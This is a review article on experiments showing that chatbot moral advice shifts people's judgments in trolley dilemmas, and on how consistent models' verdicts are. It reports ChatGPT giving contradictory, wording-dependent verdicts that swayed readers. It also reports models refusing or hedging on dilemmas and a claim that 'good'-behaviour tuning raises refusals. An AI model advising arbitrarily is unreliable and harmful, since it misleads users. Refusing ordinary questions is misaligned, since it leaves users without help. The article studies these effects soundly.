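# How chatbot moral advice influences people's judgments in sacrificial dilemmas

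## What is a sacrificial dilemma, and how is the effect of advice on it measured?

A sacrificial dilemma is an imagined case in which someone can save several people only by killing one other person or letting that person die. Philosophers invented the best-known examples, the trolley cases, to test moral principles, and psychologists later used them to study how people make moral judgments. Since December 2022, researchers have also used them to study advice from chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Participants read a trolley case and a short text that advises for or against the sacrifice, then say what they think is right. The recommendation without the reasons for it is called the verdict.

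### The switch and the bridge

The original case comes from Foot's (1967) *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, which describes the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track the tram enters will die. Foot thought it obvious that the driver should steer towards the one man. She compared him with a judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. This would also sacrifice one person to save five, yet most of us are appalled by it. Her explanation was that the driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should do the least injury he can, whereas the judge would injure one man to aid others, and the duty to aid is generally weaker than the duty not to injure.

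In *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1976) describes a case in which the trolley driver has died of shock and a passenger called Frank can turn the trolley. The course notes *Thomson's Other Method of Trolley Cases* quote this case at length. If Frank does nothing, he kills nobody and merely fails to help. Thomson expected anyone who thinks the driver may turn the trolley to think Frank may too, but Foot's ranking of duties seems to forbid Frank from turning it. The paper also describes a man called George who could shove a fat man into the trolley's path, a case that MIT OpenCourseWare quotes in its reading questions.

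Modern experiments mostly use two dilemmas derived from these cases. In the switch dilemma, pulling a lever diverts the trolley from five people to one. In the bridge (or footbridge) dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person off a bridge into its path. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, reported that everyone she asked said Foot's driver may turn the trolley, and everyone she asked about the push said it was not permissible.

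Large samples show the same order but much less agreement. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) collected answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. Averaged over countries, 81% chose the sacrifice in the switch dilemma and 51% in the bridge dilemma, where the textbook summary is that most people reject the push. Acceptance was higher for the switch in every country. The visitors selected themselves, and about a third were young, college-educated men, which may have raised the figure for the push. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found far lower acceptance in a survey of 111 Japanese adults, with 50.5% accepting the switch and 22.5% the push. The order looks dependable, but the levels of acceptance do not, and those levels matter a good deal when people are given advice.

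Awad and colleagues give two reasons why pushing a man off a bridge seems worse than throwing a switch: his death is the means of saving the five, whereas the death of the man on the side track is a side effect, and pushing takes personal force. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, draw on dual-process theory, according to which the push sets off a strong emotional reaction that usually overrides slower reasoning about costs and benefits. Undergraduates in their study rated the morality of what a railway worker or an AI program had done on a 100-point scale. Acting and not acting scored about the same in the switch case, but in the bridge case pushing averaged 38 and not pushing 64.

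### Two moral theories and no answer key

Utilitarian ethics judges an act by its consequences for everyone affected. Throwing the switch and pushing someone off the bridge both kill one person and save five, so utilitarians tend to approve of both. Kant's ethics requires treating a person "always as an end and never as a means only". Thomson's test for whether an act uses someone as a means is whether it could still save the five if that person had vanished just before it. Throwing the switch still could, but pushing could not, because it saves the five only by using the person's body to stop the trolley. The Kantian objection to pushing is that it uses a person in this way. Kant's principle gives less guidance on the switch dilemma, which Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, call "more ambiguous" for a Kantian.

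Thomson did not think the test settled the matter. She imagined a case in which the side track loops back to the main one, and the single workman on it is heavy enough to stop the trolley before it reaches the five. The bystander then needs the workman just as the pusher needs the man on the bridge, but she could not believe that the extra track makes a major moral difference. (In the 42-country data, 72% accepted the sacrifice in this loop case, a share between those for the other two cases.) She proposed that one may redirect an existing threat from more people to fewer, as long as the means do not themselves infringe anyone's rights. Shoving a man infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt, while turning a trolley does not infringe anyone's. She admitted that it was not clear to her why such an exemption should exist.

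Philosophers also disagree with one another. In a 2020 survey of philosophers reported on PhilPeople's *Footbridge* page, 22% favour pushing and 56% favour not pushing, with the rest undecided or unhappy with the question. For the switch, PhilPeople gives 67% for pulling the lever and 21% against. Even a large majority would not establish which answer is correct. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers decline to claim that the majority views in their survey are a guide to the truth, because it is unclear whether philosophy converges on it.

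Researchers can't check whether advice makes people's judgments more accurate, which would be the most natural way to study it. They can compare a weather forecast with the weather, but they have no comparable way to score a verdict on the bridge dilemma. They can still check whether an advisor is consistent. If it recommends the sacrifice under one wording of a question and opposes it under another, at least one of those answers is wrong, even if nobody can say which. Researchers can also measure how far advice moves people's judgments in either direction.

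### What advice usually does

Most research on advice-taking concerns quantities. People make an estimate, hear an advisor's figure and revise their own. If a person first guesses 100, hears 140 and settles on 110, the advice has moved the estimate a quarter of the way to the advisor's figure. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reviews this work and reports that people typically discount advice, sticking too closely to their own first estimate.

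How much people discount advice depends partly on the advisor. They give more weight to advisors who seem expert and trustworthy, and they infer expertise from a track record, experience or merely confidence. On matters of taste, they prefer advice from people like themselves. People also resist advice on estimates more than advice on choices. They follow analytical recommendations, such as those based on market research, more readily than intuitive ones, though the difference is smaller on matters of taste.

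A chatbot looks like a weak advisor by these standards, because it is unlike its reader and has no moral convictions of its own. People may also be averse to algorithms, meaning that they prefer human to machine advice for reasons that the quality of the advice does not explain. Some studies find this aversion, others find a preference for algorithms, and several find no difference. Krügel and colleagues nonetheless argue in the same 2025 paper that people facing a moral dilemma may welcome any advice that relieves them of the burden. That is plausible, but the older literature supports it only in part. It shows that people seek advice more readily on difficult tasks but, by Krügel and colleagues' own account, not that they use it more.

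### The advice effect and the no-advice control

A trolley judgment is usually a yes or a no, so nobody can move a quarter of the way. Researchers therefore compare groups. They assign some people at random to read advice for the sacrifice and others to read advice against it, then count how many in each group approve. The advice effect is the difference between the two shares:

D = P(approve | advised for) − P(approve | advised against)

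What each participant reads is chosen at random, so the groups should have judged similarly, on average, if they had all read the same thing. A D well above zero is therefore good evidence that the advice changed people's answers.

It does not reveal which advice did the work. Take some invented numbers: 60% approve of the push after advice for it and 20% after advice against it, so D is 40 percentage points. Perhaps the favourable advice won over people who would have refused to push. Perhaps they were willing all along, and the unfavourable advice put them off. To find out, researchers need a no-advice control, a group that judges the dilemma without advice. Call the share approving in that group b. Then

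D = [P(for) − b] + [b − P(against)]

where P(for) and P(against) are the same two shares in shorter notation. The first bracket is the movement that advice for the sacrifice produced, and the second is the movement that advice against it produced. The baseline b cancels out of the sum, which is why D can be computed without it and also why D carries no information about it.

| Invented baseline b | Moved by advice for (60% − b) | Moved by advice against (b − 20%) | D |
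|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 points | 0 points | 40 points |
| 40% | 20 points | 20 points | 40 points |
| 60% | 0 points | 40 points | 40 points |
| 70% | −10 points | 50 points | 40 points |

In the last row the advice to push has actually backfired, and D is still 40.

The baseline b has to come from a control group with the same population and wording as the advised groups, and preferably from the same random draw. Borrowing b from an earlier study can change the result. With Ikeda's baseline of 22.5% for the push, the invented effect above splits into 37.5 points from advice for pushing and 2.5 from advice against it. With the 51% of Awad and colleagues, it splits into 9 and 31, which is close to the opposite finding. The 2022 ChatGPT experiment of Krügel and colleagues had no control group, and Ikeda added one for that reason, though from a separate, earlier survey.

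Even with a proper control, the two halves of D need some care, because the baseline limits how large each can be. If 80% accept the switch without advice, advice in favour can add at most 20 points, while advice against can take away 80. Suppose the advised groups come out at 90% and 60%. Advice against the sacrifice then moved more people (20 points to 10). But advice in favour moved half of those who were still available to be moved, and advice against moved only a quarter. (This assumes that nobody moves away from the advice. Group shares show net movement only.)

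Sample size is a further problem. With 100 people per group and shares near one half, the 95% margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 14 points either way. A D of 20 would exceed that margin, but if it consists of two halves of 10, neither half would. An experiment can therefore show convincingly that advice matters without showing in which direction.

Some researchers ask each person for a judgment before and after the advice instead of using a separate control group. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 study, military cadets heard advice to minimize deaths, and their median judgment rose from 2 to 3 on a five-point scale, whether the advisor was a human or a robot. This design measures how each person's judgment changes, but people may want to stay consistent with their first answer, or may take being asked again as a hint to reconsider.

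### Changing the label and asking about the alternative

To test whether people treat machine advice differently from human advice, experimenters often keep the text the same and change only its stated source. If they compared a chatbot's text with a philosopher's, any difference in effect might come from the writing. Krügel and colleagues told some participants that an answer came from ChatGPT, "an AI-powered chatbot", and told others that the same answer came from a moral advisor, with every reference to ChatGPT removed. D is calculated separately for each label, and the difference between the two values estimates the effect of source disclosure, which means telling people whether the advice came from a machine or a human. This difference doesn't show how either label compares with giving no source at all.

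Researchers can also ask people, after they have judged, how they would have judged without the advice, and then compute D again from these hypothetical answers. If everyone could perfectly subtract the advice's influence, the second D would be zero, since the groups differ only in what they read. If the second D equals the first, people have subtracted nothing. If the actual D were 40 points and the hypothetical D were 30, people would have attributed only 10 of the 40 points to the advice. The hypothetical answers cannot replace a no-advice control, because the people giving them have already read the advice and may not want to disown a judgment they gave a minute earlier.

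### From judgment to conduct

All these measures concern what people say about an imagined case on a screen. Participants in the 2022 ChatGPT experiment spent about five minutes on it and were paid $1.25. Random assignment lets researchers conclude that the advice changed people's stated judgments, but this is much weaker evidence about what anyone would do. The usual question is whether the sacrifice is right, and people can think an act is right and still be unable to perform it. Bostyn (2018) notes that many researchers assume answers to such dilemmas reflect ethical commitments.

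Awad and colleagues cite research in which people who endorsed the sacrifice seemed less trustworthy to others, so some participants may hide a willingness to push. Advice in favour might make that view easier to admit without changing it, and D would look the same as if the view had changed. A single answer given straight after reading the advice also doesn't show whether the shift lasts until the next day. Researchers cannot stage a real trolley dilemma, so evidence about conduct has to come from smaller choices with real stakes.

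## Does a chatbot's verdict change what people judge right?

On 14 December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Krügel and colleagues asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They worded the question several ways and reset the chat each time so that earlier replies couldn't affect later ones. Some replies argued for the sacrifice and some against it. A week later, they showed these replies to Americans who had to judge a trolley dilemma, and people tended to judge as the reply they saw advised.

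Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl call measuring ChatGPT's morals beyond the scope of their study, and they do not report how many of its replies went each way. The preprint, *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (2023), reports that the first reply favoured the sacrifice and that later ones went either way at random as the researchers rephrased the question. Because the wording kept changing, the effect of wording can't be separated from the chance variation that chatbots show even when the wording stays fixed. The experiment on people did not depend on that distinction, because it needed texts from one source with opposite verdicts, and the researchers kept three for each side.

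### A screenshot and a judgment

Each participant saw a single screen with a trolley dilemma, a screenshot of one reply and a question about whether the sacrifice was right. The dilemma was either the switch or the bridge, the verdict was for or against the sacrifice, and the stated source was either ChatGPT or a "moral advisor". Each verdict came in three versions, so that the result would not depend on one wording. The researchers randomly assigned people to the resulting 24 conditions (2 × 2 × 2 × 3). They used the same six texts for both dilemmas, generated from prompts about sacrificing one life to save five in general.

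The bridge dilemma produced the larger effect. The same three researchers quote the shares in their 2025 paper on justification:

| Stated source of the text | Approved the push after advice for it | Approved the push after advice against it | Advice effect D |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 63% | 25% | 38 points |
| Moral advisor | 72% | 17% | 55 points |

The majority view depended on the text under both labels. The effect was 17 points smaller when people knew the text came from ChatGPT, but this difference just missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.054).

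For the switch dilemma, Krügel and colleagues plot the shares in a figure and report test statistics of z = 3.76 for ChatGPT and z = 3.74 for the moral advisor, compared with 5.37 and 9.94 for the bridge dilemma. The z statistic is the effect of the advice divided by its standard error. If the switch groups were about as large as the bridge groups, roughly 80 to 110 people each, a z of 3.76 would correspond to an effect of roughly 20 to 30 percentage points. That is smaller than the bridge effect but still large for a few sentences of text.

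In Science Media Centre Spain's *Reaction* (2023), the language-technology researcher Pablo Haya Coll said that a significant number of participants changed their position after reading ChatGPT's arguments. No participant had stated a position beforehand, so the experiment can't identify anyone who changed one. But the texts were assigned at random, so, setting aside for now the choice of which participants to analyse, at least 38% of people in the ChatGPT bridge groups would have answered differently had they read the opposite text. The true share may be higher, because anyone who reacted against the advice lowers D.

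### What the design leaves open

The experiment had no control group, so it cannot show how much each verdict contributed to the 38-point difference. If the baseline were 51%, as in the 42-country survey, advice for the push would account for 12 points and advice against it for 26. If the baseline were the Japanese figure of 22.5%, advice for the push would account for all 38. Krügel and colleagues say that most people disfavour pushing the stranger. If that holds for their participants, the baseline was below 50%, and advice for the push must have added at least 13 points.

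Each participant in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* saw only one reply and had no reason to suspect that ChatGPT would have argued the other way under a different wording. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether people keep following a chatbot after catching it contradicting itself, although the title may suggest that it does.

Participants had not asked the question themselves and could not query the answer. They may have wondered why a researcher would show them advice just before asking for a judgment, and some may have gone along with it out of politeness or haste. Random assignment does not remove this problem, because the advice pointed in opposite directions in the two groups, so any such compliance counts towards D.

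Krügel and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT "corrupts" its users' moral judgment. A defensible reading is that people's judgments came to depend on which of two contradictory replies they happened to see, which has no moral relevance. The conclusion can't mean that the advice made judgments less accurate, because the bridge dilemma has no agreed correct answer. Andreas Ostermaier, a co-author, says in Jørgensen's interview *How does ChatGPT deal with moral dilemmas?* (2023) that a user might as well toss a coin. Krügel and colleagues acknowledge that irrelevant changes of wording also shift people's judgments, but that is hardly a reason to add another arbitrary influence.

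### The 59% who dropped out of the analysis

The most serious weakness is that Krügel and colleagues analysed only 767 (41%) of the 1,851 US residents they recruited. After making their judgment, participants answered two multiple-choice questions about who had advised them and what the advice had been, and the researchers excluded everyone who got either answer wrong. They had announced this rule before collecting the data, so they did not choose it to make the result look better. Their reason was also sensible, since someone who never noticed the advice can't show how people respond to it.

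But participants answered the questions after seeing the advice, so their reaction to it may have affected whether they passed. Those who followed the advice probably remember it better than those who skimmed it and answered from conviction. Participants who forgot the advice may also have guessed that it matched the answer they had just given. In either case, the analysis keeps too many people who agreed with the advice and too few who did not.

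An invented example shows how much damage this could do. Suppose that the advice has no effect at all and that 45% of people approve of the push whatever they read. Suppose also that 54% of those whose judgment matches the advice pass the questions, but only 27% of those whose judgment goes against it. For every 1,000 people in each group:

| | Advised for the push | Advised against the push |
|---|---|---|
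| Approve of the push | 450 | 450 |
| Approve and pass the questions | 243 | 122 |
| Disapprove of the push | 550 | 550 |
| Disapprove and pass the questions | 149 | 297 |
| Approval among those who pass | 62% | 29% |

In this example, agreeing with the advice doubles a person's chance of passing, and the analysis would show an advice effect of 33 points where none exists, with an overall pass rate close to the real 41%. Doubling is an extreme assumption, because one of the two questions asked only about the advisor, and people can't infer that answer from their own judgment. Selection probably didn't produce the whole effect, but it could well have inflated it. An analysis of all 1,851 people would avoid this bias, but the published results cover only the 767 who passed.

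The 38-point estimate, even if unbiased, applies only to the people who took in the advice. If the other 59% ignored it altogether, the effect across everyone recruited was about 16 points. The higher figure may be closer to real use, if it is unbiased, because someone who types a moral question into a chatbot will presumably read the answer.

The group's earlier experiments on moral advice excluded far fewer participants. For *Zombies in the Loop?*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022) recruited 2,017 Americans in March 2021 and excluded about a fifth of them for failing one comprehension question. Participants had to choose between a friend and a stranger, for example as a recruiter who thinks the stranger more suitable for a job but feels obliged to the friend. An imaginary algorithm or a human advisor told them whether favouring the friend was acceptable, without giving reasons. In the first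 experiment, the algorithm supposedly imitated impartial human advisors. Its approval of favouring the friend lowered support for the stranger by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 16 points when the approval came from an impartial human, a difference well within chance. In the second, participants were told that nobody knew what the algorithm's advice was based on, but they still followed it. In the third, the algorithm supposedly imitated convicted criminals. Its advice still influenced participants, while advice from a convict did not.

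In their seminar slides *AI-Powered Moral Advisors*, Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel (2023) conclude that a human who is supposed to check a machine's decisions is "a placebo rather than a panacea". Three five-minute vignettes about hypothetical choices are far too little evidence for that conclusion. The experiments do make the ChatGPT result more credible, because moral advice from a machine changed judgments even when most participants were kept in the analysis.

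### The Japanese experiment

Ikeda repeated the trolley experiment in February 2024 with 1,814 members of a Japanese survey panel. Two of the four tasks were the switch and bridge dilemmas. In the other two, people chose between 90,000 yen now and 100,000 yen in a year, and between a male surgeon with 20 years of experience and a female surgeon with 30. Participants read advice favoring one of the two options, credited to either ChatGPT or an expert, before choosing. Judging from the test statistics, about 450 people received advice in each trolley dilemma.

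Ikeda asked GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT's paid version at the time, to write three endorsements of each option. Eight university students rated how persuasive these were on a ten-point scale, and Ikeda picked one text per option with similar ratings, about 8.2. In one example, the advice for the sacrifice was that utilitarianism seeks the greatest happiness for the greatest number, so sacrificing one person to save five is justified. Matching the texts for persuasiveness is an improvement on the American study, where the arguments for one side might have been better. But with only one text per side, the result may depend on the particular text used.

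The control group came from Ikeda's separate survey in January 2024, which supplied the baselines of 50.5% for the switch and 22.5% for the push. Its participants answered both trolley questions, the questions about money and surgeons, and several unrelated questionnaires, any of which might have shifted their answers a little. With 111 people, the margin of error on the 50.5% is about 9 points either way.

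Advice changed people's judgments in the switch dilemma. Ikeda compared five groups (the control group and the four combinations of source and verdict) and found that approval of the sacrifice differed between them far more than would be expected by chance. Cramér's V, which measures the strength of the association from 0 to 1, was 0.264. Approval was higher than average after advice for the sacrifice and lower after advice against it, whichever source the text named. In the bridge dilemma, approval did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.306, V = 0.092).

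A non-significant result can hide a real effect, so it is worth asking how large an effect Ikeda could have missed. The chi-square statistic that Ikeda reports puts a ceiling on it. With n people in each of the four advised groups, the advice effect in the sample, averaged over the two sources, cannot exceed

D = √(χ² / 4n)

For the switch, χ² was 39.2 and n was about 113, so D was at most 29 points. The true figure is probably not far below that, since all four groups moved in the advised direction. For the bridge, χ² was 4.8, so D was at most about 10 points. Allowing perhaps 8 points for sampling error raises that limit to 18. The American bridge effect was 38 points, with a margin of about 14, so its lower end is 24. The difference between the two bridge results is hard to explain by chance alone.

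| | Krügel and colleagues, United States | Ikeda, Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Advice texts | ChatGPT's own replies, three per verdict | GPT-4 texts written to order, one per verdict |
| People analysed | 767 of 1,851 | All 1,814, about 450 per trolley dilemma |
| No-advice control | None | 111 people, surveyed earlier |
| Switch dilemma, D | Roughly 20 to 30 points | At most about 29 points |
| Bridge dilemma, D | 38 points (ChatGPT), 55 points (moral advisor) | At most about 10 points |

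### Why did the push resist in Japan?

The bridge result would have been visible without a control group, contrary to what Ikeda writes, because the baseline cancels out when the two advised groups are compared. The groups advised for and against the push differed a great deal in the United States and hardly at all in Japan. A badly matched control group could distort how much of the switch effect is attributed to each verdict, but it can't erase a difference between two groups that received advice.

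Exclusions explain more of the gap. Ikeda reports no comprehension check and analysed everyone, so the Japanese data include people who barely glanced at the advice, while the American data leave them out. If including such people shrinks the American effect on the bridge from 38 points to 16, the gap with Japan is much smaller. But inattention should have weakened the effect on the switch just as much, and there the Japanese participants moved about as far as the filtered Americans. So the exclusions may account for part of the gap on the bridge, but they don't explain why the dilemma with the larger effect differed between the two countries.

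Ikeda explains the Japanese results by proposing that logical advice does not influence decisions driven by negative emotion. This fits the dual-process account of the push, and it would be enough if there were only the Japanese results to explain. But Americans presumably also recoil from pushing a stranger off a bridge, and advice changed their judgments most on that question. Ikeda therefore suggests that emotional factors may matter more for persuasion in Asia than in the West. This remains a guess, because no experiment has given both populations the same texts. It is also in slight tension with Ikeda's earlier remark that Asians and Westerners do not differ in their trolley judgments, although people could agree without advice and still respond to advice differently.

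The texts also differed. Americans read screenshots of replies to a question about sacrificing one person for five, while the Japanese read a short paragraph written to support one option. The Japanese paragraph may have been too dry to overcome a strong aversion but persuasive enough to settle a close call. The students' ratings don't rule this out, because eight people can rate a text as persuasive without it changing anyone's mind.

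In the Jørgensen interview, a year before Ikeda's results appeared, Ostermaier said he and his colleagues had a hunch that people are easier to influence when they are uncertain. He called the push the tougher of the two dilemmas. Ikeda's results fit the hunch if people are also uncertain when opinion is divided. Japanese participants were evenly split on the switch, where advice changed judgments, and mostly opposed to the push, where it did not. The American results would also fit if Americans were evenly split on the push and mostly agreed about the switch, roughly like the 42-country averages (51% for the push and 81% for the switch). This would reconcile the two experiments without assuming that culture affects how people respond to advice. But it requires an American baseline that Krügel and colleagues never measured and that contradicts their own statement about what most people think.

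Ikeda's surgeon task suggests that a lopsided baseline alone doesn't protect people from advice. Ikeda chose the pair of surgeons so that the baseline would match the bridge dilemma, and 21.6% of the control group preferred the less experienced man. Yet the groups differed more on this task than on any other (V = 0.348), mainly because advice to choose the man raised his share. People may have had only a weak preference for the more experienced surgeon but a firm objection to the push in the bridge dilemma. Ikeda did not ask how confident people were, and the baseline share doesn't measure how strongly they held their views.

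Uncertainty about the particular dilemma seems the most promising of these explanations, and exclusions probably inflated the American figure. A study that used the same texts in both countries, with a randomized control group and a confidence rating, would mostly settle the question.

### Who changes their answer?

Ikeda also looked at which people were susceptible. Participants filled in a scale of "personal fear of invalidity", which measures how hard people find decisions and how prone they are to reconsider them, and a scale of trust in artificial intelligence. Ikeda expected both to matter. Among the 906 people advised by ChatGPT, each additional point on the seven-point fear scale raised the odds of a changed answer by about 35% (p = 0.015), but neither belief in the social benefit of AI nor distrust of its honesty made a detectable difference. Among the 908 people advised by an expert,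 each additional point on the fear scale raised the odds by about 27% (p = 0.044).

This is weak evidence that people rely on a chatbot because they doubt themselves rather than because they trust it. The regressions pool the trolley dilemmas with the questions about money and surgeons. They also do little to explain who changed their judgment (the pseudo-R² is 3% for ChatGPT's advice and under 1% for the expert's), and the regression for the expert's advice is not significant overall.

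The larger problem is how Ikeda measured change. After people chose, Ikeda asked what they would have chosen without the advice, and counted them as changed if the two answers differed. This misses anyone the advice influenced without their noticing, which could be many people, given that 80% of the American participants said they would have judged the same without advice. People who habitually reconsider decisions may also be quicker to admit that advice played a part. Fear of being wrong would then predict whether people notice or admit the influence, and might be unrelated to how much the advice influenced them.

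### Later experiments, and a randomized control

Other experiments have since found that machine advice shifts moral judgments. In a follow-up by Krügel and colleagues with 1,269 participants, later titled *Justification optional*, people accepted advice as readily without reasons as with them. The military cadets in *Robots in the moral loop* shifted their judgments towards the advice of a robot or a human, but often shifted back when the next piece of advice contradicted it. This suggests that some of the shift is shallow. A study with only one text and one question cannot detect such reversals.

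The most useful addition is Wolff's (2026) German doctoral dissertation, *What Should (A)I Do?*, which randomly assigned 1,168 people to receive advice labelled as coming from an AI, advice labelled as coming from a human expert, or no advice. Most were students at the University of Regensburg, and the average age was 22. They worked through nine dilemmas adapted from earlier research. Three were everyday choices, such as whether to take a train or a bus, three were moral choices with some distance from the victim, and three were high-conflict cases, including one about an overfull lifeboat. ChatGPT wrote the advice, which gave a reason in two or three cautiously phrased sentences and was identical under both labels. Wolff's exclusion rules concern dilemmas on which nearly everyone agreed and do not filter participants by what they remember of the advice. The study therefore avoids both of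 the main objections to the American experiment.

Wolff found that deontological advice, which appeals to moral rules and in a sacrificial dilemma normally opposes the sacrifice, reliably made people more likely to choose the deontological option. Utilitarian advice had little effect. Wolff's explanation is that people readily accept advice that agrees with prevailing norms and resist advice to break them. Whether people thought the advice came from an AI or a human made no systematic difference. In another experiment in the dissertation, participants made a decision before receiving advice and again afterward. When the advice opposed their first decision, they often changed it. In sacrificial dilemmas, this was especially true of those who had first chosen the utilitarian option.

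These results are hard to reconcile with the American bridge figures. If advice for a sacrifice barely changes anyone's judgment, approval after advice to push should be close to approval without advice. The 63% who approved of pushing would then be roughly the American baseline, well above the 51% in the 42-country data and far above the figures in textbooks. If the baseline was lower, ChatGPT's case for pushing was unusually effective, and neither Wolff nor Ikeda found such an effect. Wolff's participants did not judge the push itself, and young Germans reading two careful sentences may respond differently from American panel members reading a full ChatGPT reply. Still, the two studies with a control group give reason to doubt that a chatbot can easily persuade people to approve of pushing a man off a bridge. Wolff's results suggest that it is easier to talk people out of a sacrifice.

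## Do current models still give inconsistent verdicts?

The contradictory replies in the American experiment date from December 2022, and ChatGPT seems to have stopped giving them fairly soon afterwards. In the paper on their follow-up experiment, Krügel and colleagues mention in passing, without giving counts, that ChatGPT had come to recognise the trolley dilemma reliably and no longer advised for or against the sacrifice. In later tests, OpenAI's models took sides again, at least when the question had to be answered yes or no.

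Several recent models now give the same firm verdict on the switch dilemma, but models still contradict themselves on less familiar dilemmas. How often they do so depends on whether researchers repeat the question, reword it, ask about refraining instead of acting, or use another version of the model.

### The trolley case since 2023

In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) put each trolley dilemma 1,000 times to two OpenAI models from 2024. GPT-4o was an ordinary chat model, while o1-mini was one of OpenAI's first models designed to work through a problem before answering. The switch prompt began, "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" It then required a yes or no and, to check that the model had understood the case, the number of people who would die.

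| Dilemma and model | Yes | No | Discussed without taking a side | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Switch, o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Bridge, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Bridge, o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

GPT-4o gave mixed advice on pulling the lever and never recommended the push. The newer model almost always recommended pulling the lever, and when it took a side on the bridge, it favoured the push about two times in three. Pfeffer and colleagues call this a "utilitarian turn" and suggest that more logically capable models may tend towards utilitarian answers. Comparing two models can't show that, because they differ in much besides reasoning ability. Pfeffer and colleagues also acknowledge that they used only one wording per dilemma.

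*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), a replication, reports that 303 of 1,000 GPT-4o answers to the switch dilemma favored pulling the lever and 207 opposed it. Among answers that took a side, 59% were for pulling the lever, close to the original study's 57%. But only 51% of all answers took a side, compared with 72% in the original. The refusal rate depended heavily on how the replies were coded. A strict reading gives 436 refusals, but a reading matched to the original study's reclassifies 299 of these as discussion without a verdict.

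*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) prints answers to the switch dilemma from three more recent models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1. All three answer that pulling the lever is permissible, mainly because it minimizes deaths, and give a confidence of 5 out of 5. GPT-5.5 adds that the lone worker is not used as a means as directly as in some other trolley cases.

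Someone who asks such a model about the switch dilemma today will therefore probably be told that they may pull the lever. But the answers came with a verdict, a moral theory and a confidence score, so they are a poor guide to casual chats, where a model may still set out both sides without choosing one. They also don't establish how models judge the bridge dilemma.

### Asking the same question again

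A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words and normally picks among them partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. GPT-4o's answers on the switch dilemma varied so much that if two users had each sent Pfeffer and colleagues' question, the chance of one getting a yes and the other a no would have been about 25% (2 × 0.415 × 0.307).

Later measurements on other dilemmas are lower. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude gave the same answer 97.5–98.8% of the time when sent identical prompts again two to four weeks later. A GPT model asked again within days gave the same answer 85.6% of the time.

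van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had to say who was at fault: the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. On repeated runs the models disagreed with themselves in 4–13% of cases. The cases on which a model wavered between runs were also the ones on which its verdict changed most easily when the researchers edited the post. So the advice is least stable on close calls, which are presumably the cases people most want advice about.

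### Rewording the question

Krügel and colleagues quote two prompts from December 2022: "Would it be right to sacrifice one person to save five others?" and a longer question about "the right thing to do". Readers would take these as the same question. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested how much such differences matter by editing the Reddit posts while keeping the conflict the same. Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited posts and agreed that all of them preserved the conflict.

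Verdicts changed 7.5% of the time after small edits, such as deleting a sentence or changing the weather. That is within the range of disagreement between repeated runs, so the edits may have had almost no effect. But verdicts changed 24.3% of the time when the researchers retold a post in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon.

Changing the instructions affected verdicts even more. Agreement was only 67.6% between formats that differed in ways irrelevant to who was at fault, such as whether the explanation came before the verdict or where the instructions appeared in the prompt. The sample was drawn evenly from four kinds of verdict, so it may contain more hard cases than the forum does. Some changes in verdict were also minor, such as from blaming the other party to blaming no one.

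In an earlier paper, *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) report that even relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' answers. They conclude that previous claims about models' moral preferences can't be upheld.

*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) tested whether models such as GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max answer consistently when a dilemma is reworded. GPT-4o wrote two rewordings of each dilemma in a random fifth of the set, and the models gave their view on a rating scale. A model's most common answer was identical across all three wordings in only 50–75% of dilemmas, depending on the model. These figures overstate the inconsistency, because moving one step along the scale counts as a change even if the model still leans the same way. The ranking of dilemmas by how strongly the model agreed hardly changed (a rank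 correlation of at least 0.87). Rewording seems to affect how strongly these models lean more than which way, although one step can reverse the advice for a dilemma near the middle of the scale.

Small models can contradict themselves even when told which moral theory to apply. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three small open models three related questions about each scenario under each of three theories (deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics). They then translated the replies into formal logic and looked for contradictions. The contradiction rate ranged from negligible to 78%. Some of these contradictions may be reasonable changes of emphasis, because the three questions brought out slightly different tensions in the scenario. The models were also far smaller than those behind the leading chatbots.

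### "Should I act?" and "should I refrain?"

Rewording a question can also reverse what a yes means. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a roommate who needs help while you are on an important call. It is contradictory to answer no to both "Do you leave the call to help?" and "Do you stay on the call rather than help?"

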